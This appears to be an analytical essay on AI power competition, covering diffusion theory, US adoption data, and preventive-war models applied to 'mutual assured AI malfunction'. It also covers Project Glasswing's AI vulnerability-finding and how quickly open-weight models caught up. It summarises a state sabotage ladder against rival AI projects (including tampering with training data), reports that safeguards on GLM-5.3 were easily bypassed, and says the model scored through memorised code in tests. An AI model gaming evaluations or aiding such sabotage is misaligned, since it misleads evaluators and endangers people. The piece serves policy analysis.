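In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest economic gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which eventually improve work in many industries. In his account, these gains arrive slowly and go mostly to the country that spreads the technology most widely, whether or not it invented the technology. This differs from a familiar account of economic history, in which a country rises by inventing the most important new products first and taking the profits while its lead lasts.

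One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. He gives more credit to machine tools and the "American system" of manufacturing, in which specialised machines made interchangeable parts, than to the usual explanation of steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in those four industries, according to a New Yorker article that Ding's publisher quotes. A better cutting machine was useful to makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles, so one improvement could raise output in several industries. To use such machines, firms needed many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors, and Ding strongly emphasises the schools and institutions that trained those engineers.

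The rivalry between Japan and the United States in the 1980s is a harder test of the theory. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and according to the familiar account, Japan should then have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding points out that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

Ding's theory rests on only a few industrial revolutions. In all of them, the country that spread the technology could also get hold of it, but China has a shortage of chips, which restricts both how many people can use AI and what developers can train. Countries also differ in how well their firms absorb new methods, and a government can order adoption even if its firms don't know how to use the technology. The theory is also about national power over decades, so even if it is right, an eight-month lead could still decide a military crisis.

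### Resilience over decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can advance very fast while product development and adoption stay slow.

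Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric motors. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, an American supplier of medical software, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars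 needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of trial and improvement because they could not be allowed to learn by crashing repeatedly on public roads.

If AI spreads this slowly, governments have time to build *resilience*, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean acting in advance so that a shock does less damage when it comes. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
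- building capacity, for example through risk research and technical expertise in government
- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI
- spreading control over AI, for example through competition and open models

They think the first three would help whatever happens with AI, so these have high carry-over. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. They reject export controls and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think such limits can't be enforced in the long run and leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their failures.

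Narayanan and Kapoor also object to deciding how much to commit to a window by multiplying its value by its probability. There is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. That is sensible for cheap measures, but a government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on an early window, and any split of that budget implies a rough judgement about the odds.

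### How fast American firms are adopting AI

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms every two weeks about their use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 per cent from mid-December to early May. By July it was about 22 per cent.

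Firms recently predicted their use of AI fairly accurately, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 per cent.

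Earlier figures are much lower, but they are not directly comparable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The rise from about 9 per cent in mid-2025 to 18 per cent that winter therefore does not show that AI use doubled in half a year.

On the current question, the share rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If it kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 70 per cent in mid-2034. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If the share followed a logistic curve, the standard version of this shape, it would reach 70 per cent in early 2032. Both projections are far slower than the State Council's timetable for China, though the Chinese rate covers devices and agents and the American one covers firms.

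The number of firms using AI also doesn't show how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but they were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. It is therefore not clear that AI is spreading faster in a way that matters for productivity.

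### If AI takes over AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks developers might soon build an AI system able to develop its own successor, and he expects this to transform the economy. The strongest objection to steady adoption starts from this possibility and doesn't depend on disputing any claims about factories or hospitals.

An AI company that automates its research can use the automation itself without persuading cautious buyers or waiting for a regulator, and most failed experiments waste only computing time. In these respects AI research looks more like AlphaZero's chess than like driving. AI could therefore take over much of the work inside a few companies while most firms elsewhere were still deciding whether to buy it. The results might also matter without wide adoption, since a single military or intelligence agency could use a much stronger model for hacking or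 weapons design. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not answer this part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however quickly methods improve, someone must still turn them into products, and people must still learn to trust them and reorganise their work. They also doubt that research will suddenly accelerate, because developers already rely heavily on AI and are more likely to automate the rest of their work gradually. In an exchange with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that self-improving AI would also be adopted slowly. He cited ChatGPT's reasoning models, which few users took up at first even though they were available.

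Narayanan (2026) has since limited the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, he said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Clark and others who expect AI to build its own successors are predicting something very like one.

A small calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a country's gain from AI is the share of work that uses it multiplied by how useful it is. A leader uses AI in 20 per cent of its work and a follower in 60 per cent, but the leader's models are L months ahead. If usefulness doubles every d months, the leader gains more when

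2^(L/d) > 60/20, or L > d·log₂3.

If usefulness doubles every 12 months, the leader needs to be 19 months ahead to make up for its narrower use. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, a lead of under five months is enough. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's current advantage at four to eight months, which is too short in the first case and about long enough in the second. The numbers for adoption and doubling are invented. The follower would also do better if its developers learned from wide use how to improve their models, as in Sytsma's work for RAND.

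Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the second case. They accept that automated research might make models improve on tests four times as fast, but they do not think usefulness at work would keep up. If usefulness kept doubling once a year, the leader would still need 19 months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly better models improve people's work.

### What evidence would decide between them

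Both sides expect ordinary firms to adopt AI slowly for now, so slow adoption cannot show which side is right. A rise in adoption from 18 to 22 per cent fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it would also fit the last years before a few companies automated their research. If AI has not produced large productivity gains by 2030, that would not refute the case for steady adoption either, because electricity took much longer to produce them.

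The pace of research inside the leading companies is better evidence, though outsiders will find it hard to check. If AI does a growing share of their work but their models improve no faster, something else, such as computing power or the time experiments take, is holding them back, and a short lead is worth less. If progress speeds up and followers take longer than before to match each advance, the case for a decisive early window becomes much stronger.

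Outside the companies, hours of use and changes in how firms organise work are more informative than the share of firms that use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of adoption will remain a key measure, and that they have yet to see rapid adoption in work where mistakes are costly. If hospitals or banks began handing high-stakes decisions to new models within months of release, that would seriously weaken their account. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, that would weaken their view that people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone.

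In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that readers came round to their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing. They thought one release should not change anyone's mind, in either direction, about where AI is heading.

China's programme could also test Ding's theory, if the government publishes enough detail, because cities and industries will reach their targets at different times. It would support the theory if those that adopt AI early and use it heavily pull ahead in output per worker, even with models that lag behind the American frontier. If they only end up with more smart devices, penetration rates will have been the wrong thing to measure.

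## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects to fall behind in AI can import more chips, use AI more widely, or try to stop the leader. One side's window of advantage therefore gives the other a reason to act first, while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they expect the great powers to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument updates an older one about why states start wars against rivals that are gaining on them.

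### Why a state might attack before it weakens

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that fighting would produce. One reason they sometimes fail to, James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but one side cannot be relied on to keep it. A rising state may offer its neighbour generous terms today, but it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger, and no court can hold it to its promise. The neighbour can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

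The declining state fights, Fearon writes, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. This can happen even if it expects no attack and neither side misjudges the other or wants conquest. In 1914 Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But Austria and Germany knew that a stronger Russia would have no need to keep such a promise.

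In an invented example, a prize is worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.5 now but only 0.2 later, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state loses 0.1 by fighting. The rising state can offer the declining state the whole prize in the first period to keep the peace, but in later periods it will offer just enough to make war not worth fighting.

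If the prize lasts two periods, war now is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the declining state. Peace is worth up to 1 in the first period and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the second, or 1.1 in all, so it should accept. If the prize lasts four periods, war now is worth 1.9 and peace at most 1 + (0.2 × 3 − 0.1) = 1.5, so it should attack. Attack already pays at three periods, by 1.4 to 1.3. With a chance of winning of p now and q later, attack pays when the number of periods, n, satisfies

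n > (1 − q)/(p − q).

The rising state can hand over at most one period's prize before the balance shifts, but its rival's loss of power affects every period after that. Claiming that an AI lead would last indefinitely means claiming that n, the number of periods, is very large, which makes both a sprint for the lead and a rival's attack look worthwhile.

The cost of war has dropped out of the formula. The rising state exploits its rival's reluctance to fight, so the declining state loses 0.1 whether it fights now or gives way later. Cost matters more in a version by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize in every period and the declining state makes the offers. If the prize lasts and both states are patient, a shift of Δ in the chance of winning leads to war when

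Δ(1 − d) > d.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning needed for war to pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 20% | more than 25 |
| 40% | more than 67 |
| 50% | no shift is large enough |

According to the theory, no AI lead is large enough to justify a nuclear war, because the war would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. Ruining a rival's training run would destroy very little, so the theory gives more reason to expect sabotage than war.

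But sabotage also achieves less than war. In Powell's model, the winner of a war eliminates the loser, whereas sabotage only postpones the shift in power. If each side's share of the prize followed its chance of winning, a one-period delay would be worth 0.3 to the declining state in the example. That state would then face the same choice again. If it found sabotage worthwhile once, it would probably do so again, so governments should expect repeated sabotage.

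### Whether states act on this reasoning

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concludes more cautiously that preventive reasoning made German leaders in July 1914 much readier to risk war but was not enough to cause it. They feared Russia's growth but seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

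A list of wars also leaves out the windows that states did not act on. Richard Ned Lebow examined whether states take advantage of windows in *Windows of opportunity* (1984). Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when Russia was weak from revolution and defeat by Japan, then took a much greater risk in 1914 against a recovered Russia. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954 but decided against it.

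*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare", so history offers few close tests of whether they lead to preventive war. A fast intelligence explosion could produce a bigger shift than any past one. The rarity of past preventive wars is therefore only weak reassurance about AI.

States also act on imagined windows. Van Evera counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war, and inspectors afterwards found none of the active weapons programmes it was meant to stop. Governments will find AI projects at least as hard to judge from outside as weapons programmes.

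A state that discovers it is behind may also take reckless steps short of attack. According to Van Evera, Soviet leaders caused the 1962 Cuban missile crisis because they learned in late 1961 that the United States had nuclear superiority and feared that the Americans might use it to subjugate them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state's bid for AI dominance endangers its rivals, because the state can dominate them if it controls its system, and they suffer along with everyone else if it loses control. Rivals will therefore sabotage any such bid, and a state that expects this has little reason to make one. They think the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

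*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly drastic measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to tamper secretly with the training data or the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling of a data centre. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that this would be necessary.

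The strategy calls for governments to prepare for this before a crisis. States should build up the cyber weapons they would need and tell each other how they would respond to different provocations. They should put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI and accept some inspection, so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre by mistake. Alongside deterrence, the strategy calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and investing in domestic chipmaking.

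A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is prepared in advance and carried out only if something triggers it. Some of the preparations would stay useful longer than others. Inspection arrangements could still be useful a decade later, but secret access to a rival's computers is lost when somebody finds and repairs the flaw it depends on.

The nuclear comparison is misleading about timing. A nuclear power can still punish an attacker after the attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be able to defend itself. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, strong restrictions on a leader with self-reinforcing AI worked better when they began early, which is another reason for a lagging state to hurry.

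### Seeing, reaching and warning

A state can strike a rival's AI project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that governments cannot be sure how far their rivals have got, or what their rivals know about them. It gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it came to light in 2023.

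Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to provide much of what a state needs to know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate security at AI companies as low, which supports that expectation for now. But the companies have good reasons to improve their security, and if they succeeded, deterrence by sabotage would become less reliable. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether its chips are running services for customers or AI research.

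The threat itself is similarly hard to prove without weakening it. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need to compromise. Japan could not correct them without revealing its plans and making victory less likely. Access to a rival's computers raises the same problem, because a state that shows it has the access will probably lose it, whereas missiles are a much better deterrent because a state can display them and still use them.

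The risk of losing such access also encourages its holder to use it early. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives the advantage to the other side. If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, the pressure to strike first can rule out peace even when a state's chance of winning is 56 per cent if it attacks first and 44 per cent if it is attacked.

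A project spread over many sites is harder to stop. If a country's computing power doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back only a year, and destroying a tenth sets it back less than two months. Some targets may also be in other countries. Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad, so an attack on it would hit data centres in countries not involved in the dispute.

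Supporters of the strategy can reply that the largest training runs need many chips working closely together, and that a state would need years to build well-protected sites, giving rivals time to act. Corrupted software might also follow a project from one site to another. This reply is fair for a single large training run but weaker for automated research, which developers could divide into many separate experiments. Attacking a building also cannot destroy a finished model that its owner has already copied elsewhere.

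It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, but a company can approach that point gradually by having people do slightly less of the work each month. A state could stop just short of any line its rival drew, or it might think the rival was bluffing. Fearon finds that an announcement does not change what the other side demands if it has no downside for the state making it, because a state with no intention of fighting would announce the same thing. States can make threats believable by taking steps that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, but that raises the risk of war. A small act of sabotage would be a convincing warning, but it could also start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

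A vague threshold for sabotage has some value, since a cautious government may stay well below it. But deterrence also requires reassuring governments that they won't be sabotaged if they stay below the threshold, because a government that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The conflict could also escalate quickly. AI Prospects describes how a nuclear power that believed it was losing the race might detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the rival would only respond in kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, especially where states cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. They still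 think carefully designed deterrence might be a better choice than racing.

### When a state would rather hold back

Threats may be less necessary if states have their own reasons not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to artificial superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Artificial superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in almost every economically relevant field. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe that harms both states is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, particularly if its rival pauses.

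The result depends mainly on C, the cost of catastrophe, measured in units of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

| Assumption | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
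| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on trust. The thresholds are fairly low for anyone who takes human extinction seriously, though political leaders may not give it that much weight. Making defeat less terrible lowers both thresholds, as does uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

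The result changes if one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the winner takes everything. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead can therefore make it easier for both sides to show restraint, because the leader no longer needs to be sure that the follower will pause too, but at moderate values of C the danger comes from the follower.

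In the model, the contest continues even when states pause. Each state's chance of winning still depends on its abilities, and one of them still gets the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues also leave out attacks. They use "preemption" to mean a mutual race, although each state might prefer to sabotage the other. When only the follower races, a leader that had paused could threaten sabotage to make the follower pause too. This use of the threat would be narrower and more defensible, but the follower could use the same weapons against the leader.

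States in this model choose only once. Roussel and colleagues point to a 2026 RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adds the returns a state earns along the way and its beliefs about timelines. Those returns make stopping harder, since a state that pauses gives up income now to avoid a disaster that may never happen.

### Whether a steady build-up provokes less than a sprint

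Powell's condition for war depends on how much power shifts in a single period, so the pace of a shift matters as well as its size. If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, a shift of more than 11 percentage points leads to war. A rival that gains 30 points at once therefore gives the other side reason to attack. If the rival instead gains 10 points in each of three periods, no single step is large enough to cause war, and the two sides can adjust their bargain after each one. Powell also reports Fearon's later result that war need not follow even when each concession strengthens the side that receives it, as long as power changes gradually.

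A period here is best understood as the time two governments need to reach and carry out a new agreement, which may be a year or more for great powers. If a developer gained a decisive lead in six months, the governments would have no time for a new agreement, but if the same gain took ten years, they would have time for several rounds of bargaining.

Visibility can stop a rival from mistaking ordinary growth for a secret sprint. But in Fearon's account, preventive war happens when both sides agree about which is gaining, so an open sprint would mainly show the rival how little time it had left to attack. Openness is therefore much safer at a steady pace. AI Prospects proposes ways for rivals to verify each other's systems without seeing technical secrets, and suggests starting with joint work on verification and defence.

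A rising state can also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China comes too late, because the United States would make its offer only once it was clearly going to win and nobody could force it to keep its promise. An offer would be more convincing if, before then, China received something it could keep, such as computing power or a right to inspect American projects.

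Steady spending can still lead to sudden shifts in power, however. Powell gives the example of a mountain pass, a small piece of territory that abruptly changes the military balance. AI taking over AI research might have a similar effect, and a developer could reach that point after years of steady investment. Governments that want to avoid provoking an attack would then have to monitor AI capabilities as well as rivals' spending.

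The burden of a long rivalry can also lead to war. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. Eisenhower's 1953 memorandum on preventive war reflected the same worry. A steady build-up is therefore safest when rivals can easily tolerate it, as they can with better power grids or more secure software. A permanent expansion of cyber weapons, though also steady, gives rivals a continuing reason to strike first.

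## Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a concentrated, time-limited effort to make widely used software more secure. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it first to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

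### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Two months earlier, Anthropic had released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, to everyone. In prerelease tests, it found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described "a race between defenders and attackers" in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) and wanted defenders to have the tools as fast as possible. Anthropic decided to give defenders access to Mythos Preview first.

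Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

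Anthropic expected other developers to have such models before long, including some who might not try to prevent misuse. Graham estimated this would take six to 18 months. Anthropic hoped that repairs made in that time would give defenders "a durable advantage".

Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

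### How soon others caught up

The head start could end in three ways: a rival laboratory could develop a similar model, someone could publish one for anyone to download, or criminals could start using AI to find and exploit flaws. All three happened, at different times.

A rival laboratory caught up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated attacks with many steps. It published results for Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of May it had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the same simulated attack on a network. That was less than two months after Glasswing began, whereas the earliest date in Graham's forecast was October. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before April, so the short gap reflects how close the two companies already were, not how fast OpenAI could have caught up from further behind.

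Success in one simulation means that Anthropic could no longer decide alone who had this ability, though it doesn't prove that two models are equally capable. Attackers did not automatically benefit, because OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, so it can vet customers and refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight model is more useful to attackers because they can run it without anyone watching.

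In July AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI finds the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counts the months between their releases. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on narrow tests of specific skills, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

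*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, though its general abilities were closer to those of a model from December 2025. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, later beat GLM-5.2 in a CAISI test of exploit development.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, the model developed working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models comparable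 to Mythos "have now arrived" and reports that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind leading American systems. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex simulated attacks, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so the best closed models had advanced further by then.

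GLM-5.3's scores may overstate how far it had caught up. Irregular also tested whether the model could spot flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what somebody has changed. Memory helps less with a flaw that was already in the original, like the one in OpenBSD. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear how much this distorts comparisons with GLM-5.3.

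AISI's method also counts from a model's release, but a developer can use its model before then. Anthropic began searching open-source software with an early version of Mythos in February, according to the May edition of its public record of the work. Open-source projects therefore had a head start of about six months over GLM-5.3, while the Glasswing partners had four to five months.

Zhipu also gave defenders a little time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to test a model but far too short to repair much software. Releasing the weights helped attackers, but it also helped the defenders whom Anthropic had left out of Glasswing, because they could now use GLM-5.3 too.

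Criminals already found models weaker than Mythos useful and did not wait for an open-weight equivalent. Google had already confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's article on Glasswing's early results, *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Google's threat researchers found an exposed server holding attack software built to research and exploit flaws. These cases do not show that criminals had anything as capable as Mythos.

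Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. The security company VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks using only two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). This may be because the repairs came in time, attackers had easier ways in, or most of the flaws were of little use to them, but the count alone can't show which.

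### From discovery to installation

A flaw goes through five stages before users are safe from it. Claude reports a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, a private report goes to the project's maintainers, who write and release a fix. Users then have to install it. Anthropic sometimes skips the outside review, particularly for maintainers who ask to receive every report.

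Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a public dashboard. On 22 May, the company's first update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave separate figures for the most serious flaws.

| Stage | 22 May, flaws rated high or critical | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
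| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fix released | 75 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | no figure | no figure |

The columns cover different groups of flaws, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Claude had already found 23,019 suspected flaws of all kinds by 22 May. The number reported in November also includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review.

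In both months, nobody had yet checked most of the suspected flaws. By November the firms had reviewed only about one in six. More than 4,000 of the flaws they had confirmed had not yet led to a report, though other people had already reported some of these.

Maintainers had released fixes for 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. In May, the share was 14 per cent for serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days it gave them. Maintainers released about 90 fixes a month between the launch and early November. At that pace, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known fix would take about four years. Anthropic probably misses some unannounced fixes, but even at three times that pace the work would take well over a year.

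In May, a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, which is not especially long. But many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other sources, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies with their own security staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, a product that then used the weaker Opus 4.7, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the number of open-source fixes Anthropic had counted by November. Anthropic attributes this gap to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security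 issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an internal "issue" may be much less serious than the flaws on the dashboard.

The number of users who have installed the fixes is the hardest figure to determine. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but device manufacturers must now add the new version to their products, and owners must update them. A published fix can also help attackers work out the original flaw, so people who update slowly may be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

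### What outsiders found

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked Glasswing since April and doubts that the results justify the claims Anthropic made at the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in early September, using the public ledger where Anthropic lists its reports. By 2 November his count had reached 217, although Claude had found nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws in the meantime.

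Garrity's count of 217 fixes is much lower than Anthropic's 629. Judging by the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger covers almost every flaw Anthropic has reported, so the difference probably comes from how the ledger labels fixes. Garrity also noticed what looked like a bug in the ledger's count of reported flaws. By either count of fixes, most reported flaws still have no known fix.

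He also found about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger and took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but this seems to be a misreading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger marks a flaw as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had already sent many of these duplicates to maintainers, who then had to deal with the same flaw twice. When Anthropic stopped counting the duplicates, its total of reported flaws fell between October and November.

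Assessments of the reports' quality vary by reviewer. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of a free scanner that Anthropic launched in October. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was less impressed. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, he decided that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

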